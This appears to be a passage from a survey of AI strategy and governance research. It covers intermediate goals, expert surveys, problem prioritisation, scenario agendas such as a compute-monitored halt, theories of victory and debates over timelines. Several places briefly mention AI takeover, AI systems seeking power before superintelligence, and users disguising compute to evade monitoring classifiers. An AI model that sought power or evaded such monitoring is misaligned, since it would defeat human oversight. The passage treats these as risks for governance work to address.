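These judgements lead to opposite policies on data centre security. Delaney suggests that people who prefer the sabotage route should want American data centres to stay below the highest grade of cybersecurity, so that China can see what is going on and interfere without using missiles. People who prefer an American race should want the data centres hardened. Both groups have reason to support research into alignment and ways of verifying an agreement.

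### Strategic clarity and intermediate goals

An intermediate goal is a state of affairs that people pursue because it should make a good final outcome more likely. Tighter security at AI companies is one example. As Delaney's analysis shows, even a goal that sounds obviously sensible may be harmful under some assumptions. Strategic clarity is well-founded agreement on which goals are worth pursuing now. Muehlhauser cared more about whether the view was well founded than whether people agreed on it. He wrote that Open Philanthropy could have enough clarity to spend large sums on a goal without a consensus among experts, although he thought clarity and consensus probably go together.

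By 2021 he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field, and had found very little consensus on which would do more good than harm. They also disagreed on more basic matters, such as whether faster AI progress makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier, partly because there were now more experienced people to disagree. This lack of clarity was one of three obstacles to making good grants. The second was that few people shared his foundation's longtermist outlook. The third, which was close to Flynn's complaint, was the difficulty of defining research projects that would clarify the goals and that people without this outlook could do. He said such people would usually approach the same question from a different angle.

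Muehlhauser also listed the research since 2015 that he had found most informative, including OpenAI's studies of how AI performance changes with scale, Open Philanthropy's reports on when transformative AI might arrive, and CSET's work on the semiconductor supply chain. Most of it answers fairly well-defined empirical questions. Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, about a society of emulated human brains, is the clearest exception. The list is some evidence against Flynn's emphasis, because it suggests that the field could learn a lot by answering questions it already had. But somebody first had to work out which questions to ask, and Muehlhauser thought that even this work had added only a little clarity.

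In 2022 Matthijs Maas, a governance researcher with a background in international law, tried to break the problem down further. His series, which begins with *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, treats strategic clarity as an understanding that has three ingredients:

- an account of the situation, such as how fast AI might advance, how it could cause a catastrophe and what governments are likely to do
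- a knowledge of the options, meaning who could act and what tools they have
- a theory of victory, which explains how some of those actions would lead to a good outcome and so allows people to choose among them

The sabotage theory's account of the situation includes what China fears and how easy data centres are to attack. The options include hardening them or leaving them exposed, and the theory of victory is a slow joint advance.

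Maas distinguishes clarity from consensus, in which almost everyone shares the same plan, and from coherence, in which different groups' plans simply do not undermine one another. He doubts that the field needs full consensus. Several groups could each follow their own well-reasoned plan, as long as the plans were coherent. Two plans would be incoherent if one group persuaded companies to harden their data centres while another relied on those data centres staying vulnerable.

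Maas set out 15 "strategic perspectives" to show where plans might conflict, including a placeholder for ideas he had not thought of. The "partisan" perspective is to help one chosen developer build transformative AI first, the "coalitional" one is to set up a joint programme to avoid a race, and "containing" is to delay or prevent the technology. One reader agreed with ten of the perspectives and thought people should pursue more or less all of them. Maas replied that a mixture was probably best while so much remained uncertain, but that some of them conflict in practice. For example, researchers would talk openly to policymakers about AGI under some perspectives and avoid the subject under others.

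Another reader suggested listing, for each perspective, the evidence that ought to change people's minds about it. This would have let researchers test the perspectives rather than only describe them, and Maas agreed. But the series stopped after its second post, and he said he would finish it as a longer report.

*Scenario planning for AI x risk* addresses theories of victory, which it considers the least developed part of Maas's scheme. It argues that researchers have written much less about them than about ways AI could cause disaster, and that a good theory should be plausible, guide action and describe a success that can last. Because neither experts nor forecasters have reliably predicted AI developments, it recommends describing several possible futures, testing strategies against each, and using the results to decide which questions are worth forecasting. This method is close to what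 Garfinkel wanted in 2017.

### Surveys of the goals

Researchers also look for clarity by surveying experts. Open Philanthropy commissioned the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that ran it in October and November 2022 and published it in March 2023. The survey defined an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. In global health, developing a cheaper malaria vaccine would be such a goal. Rethink Priorities invited 229 people it thought knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47%) answered. Respondents said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals and could suggest others. They also gave their theory of victory, estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI, and said when they expected transformative AI.

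The public announcement does not give the spread of answers. Rethink Priorities put the results in an online folder, with rules on how readers could share them. At first people had to request access, but later anyone with the link could get in. The sharing rules probably limited how much the survey could help the wider field agree, since people cannot easily settle a public argument with figures they may not be free to repeat. One reader valued the list of goals mainly for showing how much there was to work on. Such a survey can show which goals experts favour, but finding out whether a goal would help still takes an argument like Delaney's, with steps others can check.

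The survey is now dated. One of its authors commented that it came before ChatGPT and the events that followed, which had opened up new policy opportunities, so readers might notice odd omissions. Rethink Priorities considered running a follow-up after a year or two.

Later surveys have asked different questions. *New Survey* summarises a 2023 study in which Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society about 50 safety and governance practices, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders audit them. For every practice but one, most respondents agreed at least somewhat that companies trying to build AGI should adopt it. This is much more agreement than Muehlhauser had found on goals, perhaps because people can favour such practices without deciding whether AI progress should be faster or slower. Respondents can also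 agree that a company should do something without giving anything up or saying what it should do first.

*Expert Survey* (2025) turned its respondents' views into a ranking of research areas in AI reliability and security. It multiplied each area's importance score by its tractability score (how much progress extra effort would bring), for a maximum of 25. Overseeing AI agents, for example, got 4.67 × 4.22, or 19.7. Forecasting AI capabilities ranked first, and six of the top ten areas were about better tests for dangerous capabilities. The respondents preferred this kind of practical work to theory.

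Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) consulted European policymakers, researchers and NGOs from outside the field's usual circle about tensions in European AI governance, a subject that covers far more than transformative AI. They used a two-round Delphi study, in which a panel of experts answers more than one round of questions to show where its members agree and disagree.

*Big Picture AI Safety*, based on interviews with 17 people, came closer to asking about theories of victory, though it says it is not a systematic survey. A handful of interviewees objected to the whole project because they thought people in AI safety already spend too much time on theories of how their work will have an impact. None of these studies repeated Rethink Priorities' questions about the 53 goals, so they cannot show whether experts agree on those goals more than they did in 2022.

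## How researchers judge which problems are worth taking on

Many AI strategy researchers choose between questions by comparing them on three factors: how much a full answer would be worth (importance), how much progress extra effort would bring (tractability), and how little effort the question already receives (neglectedness). Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) created this framework to compare whole causes, such as global health and criminal justice reform. 80,000 Hours then turned it into a calculation with help from staff at FHI.

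### A product of three ratios

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". The aim is to estimate how much good one more person would do by working on a problem. This is hard to guess directly, so the framework splits it into three ratios:

- Importance is the good done divided by the share of the problem solved.
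- Tractability is the share of the problem solved divided by the percentage increase in effort.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in effort divided by the number of people added.

Tractability was originally a qualitative score, but 80,000 Hours later redefined it as the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. When scale, tractability and neglectedness are multiplied, the share solved and the increase in effort cancel out, leaving the good done per additional person.

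Suppose a new researcher is choosing between two questions (all numbers here are invented). Question A is how governments could check that a data centre is not training a forbidden model, and 20 people already work on it. Question B is how voting should work once people can make copies of digital agents, and two people work on it. Fully answering A would do 100 units of good, and fully answering B would do 50. The researcher first guesses that doubling the effort on either question would solve 10% of it, then wonders whether 1% is more realistic for B.

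| | Importance: units of good per 1% solved | Tractability: % solved per 1% more effort | Neglectedness: % more effort per added person | Units of good per added person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Question B, if doubling effort solves 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Question B, if doubling effort solves 1% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.25 |

B is five times better than A on the first guess and half as good on the second. The two questions tie if doubling the effort would solve 2% of B, so the researcher has to judge whether the true figure is above or below 2% for a question that almost nobody has studied. 80,000 Hours considers tractability the hardest factor to score, usually, because it requires a prediction and not just a measurement of what already exists. Past campaigns against malaria and tuberculosis give some idea of what more money for global health would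 achieve, but there is no similar record for work on the voting rights of digital agents.

The researcher doesn't have to be confident that B is tractable, though. If the 10% figure has a one-in-nine chance of being right, and the 1% figure is right otherwise, the average is 2% and B is as good as A. A small chance that an untried question is easy can therefore outweigh a large chance that it is hard. This is an argument for exploring neglected questions, but it would favour almost any question that nobody works on, including those that sensible people considered and decided not to pursue. 80,000 Hours warns that neglect is only a good sign when other people have bad reasons for it. Few research institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing, for example, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard.

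The definition of a problem also affects its score. Narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health as a whole. If the researcher described question B as "the future of democracy", thousands of political scientists would count as already working on it, and it would look much less neglected. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the framework gives neglectedness too much weight.

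80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten, and adds up the scores. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when the totals differ by at least four points, a hundredfold difference, and treats a gap of three or less as a close call. B's fivefold lead in the example is only about 1.4 points. Gaps between whole causes can be far larger. For example, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on tackling factory farming. Two questions within AI strategy will rarely differ measurably by that much, so the framework is probably more useful for deciding whether to enter the field than for choosing a question within it.

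### When nobody knows how hard a question is

In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at FHI, proposed a way to reason about problems whose difficulty isn't known even to within a factor of ten. He assumed that each problem is solved all at once, when the total work on it reaches some threshold. If the threshold is somewhere between *x* and *y*, and is equally likely to fall in each doubling within that range, then the chance that *z* units of work will be enough is log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*).

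For example, suppose a question might take anything from 1 to 1,000 person-years to answer. That range contains about ten doublings, so each has about a 10% chance of bringing the answer. After the first person-year, one person can double the total by working for another year, with about a 10% chance of success. Once people have spent 100 person-years on the question without success, one more has only about a 0.4% chance. This drop is the main mathematical reason to prefer neglected problems, and it explains why 80,000 Hours measures effort in doublings. In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt extended the argument from single problems to whole research fields.

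The model fits a mathematical conjecture better than most of AI strategy because it assumes that people would recognise an answer when they found one. That is how they know that 100 years of work on a conjecture have failed. Nobody can be sure of recognising the right answer to whether China would sabotage an American AI project. Cotton-Barratt also warned that breaking a question into parts may not reveal how hard it is, since one part may contain nearly all the difficulty. Someone doing disentanglement research could therefore answer five of the six parts of a problem and be hardly any closer to a decision.

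### What an answer would change

The importance of a research question depends on what people would do with the answer. Economists and decision theorists measure this as the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it.

Suppose a foundation can fund only one of two programmes. Better security at AI companies is worth 40 units of good whatever happens. Preparing an international agreement to pause AI development is worth 100 units if governments will be able to detect cheating, and nothing otherwise. The foundation thinks there is a 30% chance they will be able to. Preparing the agreement is therefore worth 30 units on average, so the foundation funds security.

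A study that settled the question would lead the foundation to switch to the agreement in 30% of cases. The average result would then be 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58 units, compared with 40 without the study, so the study is worth 18 units. If the study is right only 80% of the time, a favourable result raises the foundation's estimate from 30% to 63%. That is still enough to change its choice, but the study is then worth only about 9 units.

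If the study is right only 60% of the time, a favourable result raises the estimate to 39%. The agreement is then worth 39 units, still slightly less than security, so the foundation chooses security whatever the study finds. The study is therefore worth nothing for this decision, although it provides evidence on an important question.

The calculation covers only choices that somebody has already listed. A study of how to detect cheating might reveal a third programme that the foundation had never considered, and exploratory research often aims at such discoveries. People also learn how tractable a question is by working on it, which 80,000 Hours counts as an extra benefit of trying new problems. A few weeks on question B might show that it is hopeless or easier than anyone had assumed.

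New researchers often don't know which decisions are still open or who will make them. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser suggests they can take on a narrow question that a more experienced person has identified as especially useful for action, even if they don't know all the reasons why. They then don't have to estimate the question's importance themselves, but they depend on that person's judgement, and experienced people in the field disagree about basic matters.

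### An agenda built from scenarios

The methods above assume that the researcher already has some questions to compare. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, produced about 400 of them for *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* by describing four ways that governments might respond to advanced AI:

- In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use them.
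- In "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere.
- In "Light-Touch", private companies go on developing AI with little interference, much as they did in 2025.
- In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to attack them, as Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed.

For each scenario they asked what would make it viable, what its main difficulties are, how people could reduce those difficulties or move to a safer scenario, and what success would look like. They consider the halt the only acceptable option, but they included the others because they think them fairly likely. One question in the agenda develops as follows:

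1. Governments agree to halt frontier AI development, at first for months or a few years.
2. To enforce the halt, they need something they can observe and control. Computer chips are a good candidate because advanced AI training needs many of them, large numbers are detectable, they are easy to count, and few companies can make them.
3. This leads to the question of how governments can monitor the chips they know about and make sure nobody is using them to break the halt.
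4. A narrower version asks for the simplest system that would work when the monitor has good access to the machines and a moderate level of trust in their owners. A government that monitors cloud companies in its own country might be in this position.
5. One possible project is to build a classifier, a program that cloud companies could use to check whether a customer's computing work breaks the rules.

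A computer scientist could start on the fifth step, but would soon need answers to other questions in the agenda. Somebody has to decide which activities are dangerous, since a halt might have to cover modifying and using existing models as well as training new ones. Customers might also disguise their work, so the classifier has to rely on differences that are hard to fake, and finding those differences is a separate question in the agenda. The classifier question is still among the more concrete ones, as Barnett and Scher admit that many of their questions are "one or two steps removed from well-scoped research projects".

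Barnett and Scher also label questions that are too vague to be projects, that suit people inside the US government or AI companies, or that nobody can make progress on yet. They star the questions they think are especially important, but starred questions and their sub-questions make up about 40% of the projects, or roughly 160, so the stars are not much help in choosing a project. They give only an overview of the institutions a pause would need because these are outside their expertise, so the shortness of that section doesn't mean the subject is unimportant.

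The agenda's priorities depend partly on its authors' belief that uncontrolled AI is the greatest danger. But some of its questions would also matter to people who reject that view. Barnett and Scher mark the question about monitoring chips as useful in all four of their scenarios except Light-Touch. An American project that wanted to stay ahead would need to know what its rivals were doing with their chips, and so would a country deciding whether to sabotage another country's project.

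*AI preparedness*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents twenty policy options for Europe and assesses how urgent, politically achievable and difficult to implement they are. To be included, an option had to perform well in all five of CFG's scenarios. This requirement protects policymakers who cannot tell which future is coming, but it also excludes options that would be extremely valuable in one scenario and useless in the other four, as some emergency preparations may be.

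### Nearcasting and theories of victory

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, suggested in 2022 that researchers concentrate on a single situation close to the present. He called this nearcasting, after "nowcasts" of who would win an election held today. In a nearcast, researchers assume that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like the current one, and consider what people should do.

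His example is an imaginary company called Magma, which has good reason to think it could build transformative AI within about a year. Its engineers train their systems with methods that already existed in 2022, by having people approve or disapprove of what the systems do on many tasks. Magma can also delay a release for safety by 6 to 24 months without expecting a less careful competitor to release transformative AI first. A researcher can then ask specific questions, such as which safety measures Magma should spend the extra months on and what it should do with a system it has good reason to trust.

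Karnofsky gave several reasons for nearcasting. A nearcast gives researchers a starting point from which to ask how the real future is likely to differ. If transformative AI does come soon, people will have little time to react, so thinking about that case in advance is especially valuable. Researchers can also repeat the exercise every few years and see how their conclusions change. This is weak feedback, because it only compares one set of guesses with another, whereas an election forecaster can check a prediction against the vote. Karnofsky expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later. He also thought his assumptions implied a faster jump to transformative AI than was likely, since under them the world would still look much as it did in 2022 a year before the technology arrived.

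Another approach is to start from success and work backwards. In a 2024 post for Convergence Analysis, Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock define a theory of victory as an endgame in which the existential risk from AI is negligible, and a strategy for reaching it. The endgame must last and must leave humanity free to change its mind about the future. "Getting lucky" with some unexpected technical barrier to AI progress does not count as a strategy, because nobody can act on it.

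Katzke and Bullock say an endgame should last, on average, several hundred or several thousand years before it fails. If the risk is constant, even an endgame expected to last 1,000 years has about a 0.1% chance of failing each year and almost a 10% chance of failing within the first century. They argue that nuclear deterrence does not qualify as an endgame for nuclear weapons, since it works only as long as the nuclear powers behave rationally enough.

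They discuss three possible theories for AI, each of which leads back to different research questions:

- A moratorium would stop AI development beyond some limit, which requires countries to agree on the limit and control access to chips. Working back from this theory leads to many of the same questions as Barnett and Scher's halt.
- An "AI leviathan" would be a powerful AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. Researchers would have to find out how to control it, who should build it and how to correct mistakes in its design after it has taken power.
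- Defensive acceleration would develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. It depends on being able to tell them apart in advance, and Katzke and Bullock concede that people often can't.

They do not choose among the theories. While the choice remains open, they would prefer actions that support several of them, such as raising public awareness of AI risk. If there are few such actions, they think it may be better to commit to one theory or a few compatible ones.

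Reasoning backwards can also identify the facts that should decide between the theories. *Analysis of global AI governance strategies* compares three strategies and finds that the best choice depends heavily on how soon advanced AI arrives and how hard alignment is. Cooperative development works best if time is plentiful and alignment is fairly easy. A bid for strategic advantage looks better if time is short, particularly if other countries seem unlikely to cooperate. A global moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard, but it is the least viable of the three. Research on how hard alignment is would therefore be very valuable for choosing between them, provided that it can produce an answer people believe.

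*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, applies the same idea to nine approaches and calls the deciding facts "cruxes". It finds that some policies, such as better cybersecurity at AI companies, are desirable under almost all of the approaches, while others depend on which approach is right. For instance, a larger American lead over China looks less valuable to people who want to preserve a balance of power. If this is correct, more research into whether companies need better security would change few decisions, because supporters of most approaches already want better security. Research into how far AI will shift power between countries could change many more.

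A theory of victory helps researchers rule out questions that only sound important, because they have to explain how the answer would contribute to a good outcome. But this check depends on the quality of the theory, and all three of Katzke and Bullock's candidate theories include steps that nobody knows how to carry out. Nearcasts are easier to picture but may describe a future that never happens. Barnett and Scher's scenarios cover more possibilities but leave the reader with hundreds of questions. The safest project is probably a question that several of these methods lead to, such as how to monitor chips.

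### Whether the field is tractable

Someone deciding whether to enter AI strategy needs to judge the field as a whole. In about 2022, AI Safety Fundamentals argued that the field was "a little tractable" because a very small number of people had already had several successes. One expert had estimated that organisations employed fewer than 20 people in total to work full-time on big-picture AI strategy. If so few people could produce useful results, there were probably still easy ones left to find.

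Besides CSET's chip map, the team's examples were:

- Open Philanthropy's research on timelines, which arguably showed that transformative AI could very plausibly arrive this century
- increasingly concrete and thorough proposals for governing AI
- research on "takeoff speeds", which persuaded many people in the field to take seriously the possibility that AI would advance gradually

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team chose its examples after the fact and had no list of failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Whether the examples count as successes also depends on the definition. The timelines research meets a fairly strict one, since Open Philanthropy used it in its own grant decisions. The work on takeoff speeds changed what researchers believed, but the team does not name a decision that it changed.

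AI Safety Fundamentals itself quotes the main reply, from Muehlhauser. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, he says that such research, which he and several others had tried, rarely manages to be probably right, persuasive to other people and complete enough to act on. Each of these conditions can fail separately. In the foundation example, a study that was right 60% of the time was worth nothing because it could not change the decision. By that standard, a field can produce many sound papers and still have little practical value.

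Research can also guide action without being correct. 80,000 Hours, which considers the record of macrostrategy encouraging, gives an example in a footnote. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted imminent global famine. President Nixon set up a commission on population growth, many Indian states required people to be sterilised to get water, ration cards or medical care, and China introduced its one-child policy. The fears were greatly exaggerated and the measures did serious harm, yet the research would count as a success if judged only by its influence. AI strategy research runs the same risk because its conclusions are so hard to check.

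80,000 Hours has a better argument that the field is tractable. It credits macrostrategy research with helping to widen the range of AI risks people work on, which now includes AI-assisted pandemics and the gradual loss of human influence over society. Adding a neglected risk to the list can be worthwhile even when nobody can say exactly how likely it is, so it doesn't require the precision that Muehlhauser wanted. But a longer list of risks is much less help to a foundation that must choose between two incompatible goals.

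Karnofsky, who has since moved to the AI company Anthropic, told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in an interview that AI safety no longer depends on people who can theorise without much guidance, and that there are now useful projects for people with almost any skills. He was talking about AI safety as a whole, much of which is technical work with faster feedback than strategy research gets. If he is right, a new strategy researcher gives up more than before by working on an uncertain question, because the alternatives are better. But someone also has to decide which of those projects to fund first, so strategy research has more decisions to influence than it had in 2022.

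## Which questions need answers now and which can wait

A deferrable question is one that researchers can leave until later without much loss. It may be extremely important. It can still wait if nobody has to act on the answer soon and answering it will be easier later. There are three separate reasons to expect that:

- Later evidence will be better. Nobody can observe a superintelligent system today, but researchers will be able to study the systems that come just before it.
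- More people will be working on the question, as governments, universities and companies pay more attention to advanced AI.
- AI systems may do the research themselves, faster and more cheaply than people can.

These reasons don't always apply together. If AI progress stalled for ten years, the field might still grow, but it would get little help from AI and learn little about more advanced systems. Few human researchers may ever study the voting rights of digital agents, but the subject could still become easy once AI can work on it.

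### The just-in-time approach

In 2026 three strategy researchers proposed a "just-in-time" approach that relies mainly on the prospect of help from AI. They reason as follows:

1. There are more open questions in AI strategy than the field has people or time for.
2. At some point AI systems, and growing human attention, will give humanity far more capacity for this research.
3. An extra study done today could then turn out to be worth a hundredth of what it seemed to be worth, or even less. The exceptions are studies that people use before that point and studies that make the AI help arrive sooner or work better.
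4. Strategy researchers should therefore concentrate on decisions that people cannot put off until then.

They call the time before this the early period, and say it ends a month or two after the world's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's level, to give the new capacity time to produce something. They roughly guess that this will take five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. They also assume that small transformations will usually come before large ones of the same kind, so the people who have to deal with superintelligence will have better tools and advice than anyone has now.

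During the early period, they expect people to have to decide which uses of AI to speed up or slow down, what work to automate first, how AI systems should behave, and how to repair checks and balances that AI has weakened. The questions they would keep fall into five groups:

- Understanding the early period, including whether a few companies will dominate the AI industry and which human institutions will still matter.
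- Preparing for early dangers, such as AI systems that seek power before they are superintelligent.
- Looking ahead to find out what would put the world in a good position for later, such as a wide distribution of power.
- Finding ways to influence events, for example by building tools that help people coordinate without also helping bad actors to collude.
- Clarifying basic concepts, such as what counts as one AI system when it is made up of several others.

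The list of urgent questions includes work on basic concepts because AI may learn to do research with existing concepts before it can invent better ones. If so, clearer concepts would make a large amount of later AI work more useful.

The proposal's proponents are sceptical of reasoning backwards from the distant future. They would look ahead to roughly the point where the world economy has grown a hundredfold, and they doubt that anyone can draw reliable conclusions about what comes after. This conflicts with Katzke and Bullock's theories of victory, which begin with an endgame that lasts for centuries.

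For later-stage subjects, the proponents would assume that a question can wait unless someone gives a specific reason why it can't. They don't think it is enough to show that a subject is important and neglected, two of the three factors in 80,000 Hours' framework. The table gives their examples, including several subjects that Forethought has published on.

| Subject | What could wait | What may need work now |
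|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Plans for aligning or governing it that assume it arrives in a world like today's | Risks from earlier systems, and how to make those systems trustworthy |
| Law | Legal regimes for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker systems that could lead to later regimes |
| Coups | Defences against coups that require very capable AI | Nearer-term concentration of power, and coalitions against later coups |
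| Space | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Basic concepts, and a rough idea of what might happen |
| Deals with AI agents | Exactly which goals would lead a misaligned AI to accept a deal | Whether AI agents will be able to make deals before anyone needs one |
| AI welfare | How companies should respond to different claims that AI systems make about themselves | Cheap precautions, and choices that would be hard to reverse |
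| Acausal trade | Most detailed arguments about it | Basic concepts, and any cases that could matter early |

They would still spend a little time on a postponed question to get a first answer, in case they have misjudged whether it can wait. They also want more of the field to adopt the approach than does at present, but not all of it.

*The first type of transformative AI* gives another reason to focus on the early period. Less advanced AI may change the world before the most powerful systems arrive. People who had prepared only for those systems might then wish they had planned for inadequate governments or learned how to run large automated research projects.

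### The case against waiting

Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, replied that the argument succeeds if researchers know a question will receive at least 100 times as much work before anyone needs the answer, but he doubted that they can know this. If there is a 50% chance of that much work and a 50% chance of hardly any, work done today loses only about half of its expected value. Projects vary so much in value that the best one on a late-stage question could easily be more than twice as good as the best one on an early question. If the chance of that much later work is 90%, today's work loses about nine tenths of its expected value, which is a much stronger reason to choose something else.

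Ord also worked out what this implies for how the field as a whole should divide its work. He assumed that the value of an extra unit of work on a question is inversely proportional to the work already done on it, as in the doublings of the previous section. Each question should then get work in proportion to the chance that it will still need today's work. For example, 33 researchers might have two equally important questions to divide between them, one of which certainly needs human work now. If AI has a 50% chance of answering the other in time, 22 people should work on the urgent question and 11 on the other. If the chance is 90%, the split is 30 and 3.

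One of the approach's proponents accepted the mathematics but not the way Ord applied it. If today's work on a late-stage question matters only when AI help fails to arrive, researchers should ask how much good the work would do in that case. The proponent thought a future without AI help would probably go worse, but wasn't sure whether strategy research would have more or less effect in it. If research did twice as much good without AI help as the original estimate assumed, a 50% chance of such help would no longer be a reason to postpone it.

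They also disagreed about how confident anyone can be. The proponent thought a probability above 90% was often reasonable, just as people before the industrial revolution could have safely predicted that humanity would be much better able to think about space strategy by the time anyone went to the Moon. Ord thought few questions would reach 90%, because people outside the leading AI companies might not have access to the best tools, AI might become good at engineering well before it was good at philosophy, and ideas need time to spread before anyone acts on them. The last point is particularly serious for proposals that governments would have to adopt, since a law or treaty can take years even if AI does the research in a week.

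Another commenter, who agreed with most of the proposal, wanted more work on AI welfare now. Early norms about how to treat AI systems may last, so there is a case for preventing bad ones and establishing good ones that require little sacrifice. The commenter also thought that when a subject is about to attract public attention, perhaps for misleading reasons, researchers who start early can make the debate saner. The proponents had partly allowed for this by keeping questions about choices that are hard to reverse. But somebody has to study a subject to find out which choices are hard to reverse.

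The same commenter pointed out that researching a question teaches people what good research on it looks like, just as it is easier to hire someone for a job you know how to do. This is a strong reason not to drop a subject completely, because people who had never worked on it would have trouble judging an AI's answers. The proponents themselves worried that early AI systems might overwhelm researchers with convincing but worthless text. The commenter also asked whether Forethought should do strategy research at all, or put nearly all its effort into handing the work over to AI safely.

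### Which arrival date to plan for

How long a question can wait also depends on when transformative AI arrives. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to settle on a date, and that the field needs a portfolio of work that accounts for this uncertainty. Many people still argue for acting as if the date were very close, because that is when the fewest people would be prepared and when AI systems would be more likely to seize control from humans (an AI takeover).

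Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026, questions this argument. It considers scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. "Leverage" here means how much good a given effort would do if a scenario came true, regardless of how likely that scenario is.

In the 2027 scenario, the world would be much like today's, a leading American company would very probably be the first to automate research, and AI would then improve very quickly. In the 2035 scenario, society would have had years to get used to AI at today's level, and China might be in the lead. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead, and AI would probably improve more slowly after research was automated than in the earlier scenarios.

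Forethought separates two ways of doing good:

- Takeover impact is the reduction in the risk of AI takeover, multiplied by the value of a future without one.
- Trajectory impact is the improvement in the value of a future without takeover, multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

Mia and Will estimated the value of a future without takeover in each scenario. Both multiplied four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly all the world's resources, that no other catastrophe occurs, that enough people with good values have power, and that society reflects on its values and reconciles them. For 2035, Mia's calculation was 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.27, on a scale where 1 is the best achievable future.

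| Estimated value of a future without takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both put 2035 highest. They rated 2027 lower mainly because of the risk that very few people would take control, and 2045 lower mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would probably have more influence. The published figures seem to contain an error, since Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting it reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%.

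Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario. To do as much good in the 2027 scenario, they would have to reduce it by about 1.3 points on Mia's figures or 1.5 on Will's. If they thought the 2035 scenario was twice as likely as the 2027 one, they would need about 2.6 or 3.1 points. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may do enough extra good in the 2027 scenario to make it the better one to plan for. Funders should probably plan for something closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well before the end of 2027.

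For trajectory impact, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for dates such as 2045, since takeover seems less likely by default if AI arrives later. Later dates also allow resources to grow. Forethought puts the past growth of effective altruism at 10–25% a year. At that rate, the movement would become roughly two to six times as large over the eight years from 2027 to 2035. The Effective Altruism Forum version of *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* bases this range partly on an estimate that the number of people in the movement grew by 10–20% a year between 2015 and 2020. The movement was small and at an early stage then, so its growth in those years is an uncertain guide to the next two decades.

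The estimates are too unreliable to establish a ranking. Mia's are three to five times as high as Will's, and Forethought says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. Forethought puts more weight on the conceptual point that the value of preventing a takeover depends on what would happen afterwards, which is true even if every number in the table is wrong.

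A commenter on *Broad Timelines* favored focusing on short timelines because they expected that work to remain fairly useful if AI took longer, whereas work aimed at long timelines would be less useful if AI came soon. This is plausible for safety techniques that engineers can apply to current models, but less so for projects that take years to produce results. Forethought's examples of such projects include outreach to school students, support for early-career politicians and building a strong AI safety community in China.

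Many questions can wait if AI arrives in 2045. Someone who expects a date that late therefore has reason to postpone more research, but still to start slow projects now, because they need the intervening years.

### AI systems as strategy researchers

In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Ozzie Gooen argues that AI could soon do much of this research. Gooen, who builds software for analysing decisions, defines an AI intellectual as a system that can carry out high-level strategic analysis and make complex judgements about as well as human intellectuals. He wrote when automated research tools such as Deep Research were new, and thought developers could build AI intellectuals with existing technology. The writers and forecasters his community trusts most rely mainly on public information and careful analysis, and he sees no reason software could not do the same.

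The usual objection is that AI improves fastest at tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Gooen replies that AI has also become better at parts of coding that are hard to check, such as writing simple and maintainable programs. He suggests testing strategic ability in several ways:

- asking a system to predict what particular experts would conclude after careful thought
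- having it play strategy games such as *Civilization V*
- scoring its forecasts
- checking its arguments for errors and contradictions

Each test leaves out part of the job. A system that predicts experts' answers perfectly will reproduce their mistakes and disagreements. Games have fixed rules and a clear winner. Forecasts show whether a system knows what is likely to happen, but not whether it has thought of the right options. Ord also warns that companies can use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, only for abilities where they can verify success. He thinks progress on benchmarks has therefore become a poorer guide to what AI can do elsewhere.

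In the comments, Gooen proposed a way to grade strategic advice before its results are known. An AI or a person recommends a strategy, and everyone agrees that the most trusted AI available in ten years will score it. Forecasting systems then predict that score now. This would give an early estimate of the advice's quality, but only if people have good reason to trust the future AI's judgment. If that AI shared the forecasters' biases, the predictions could be accurate even if the advice was bad.

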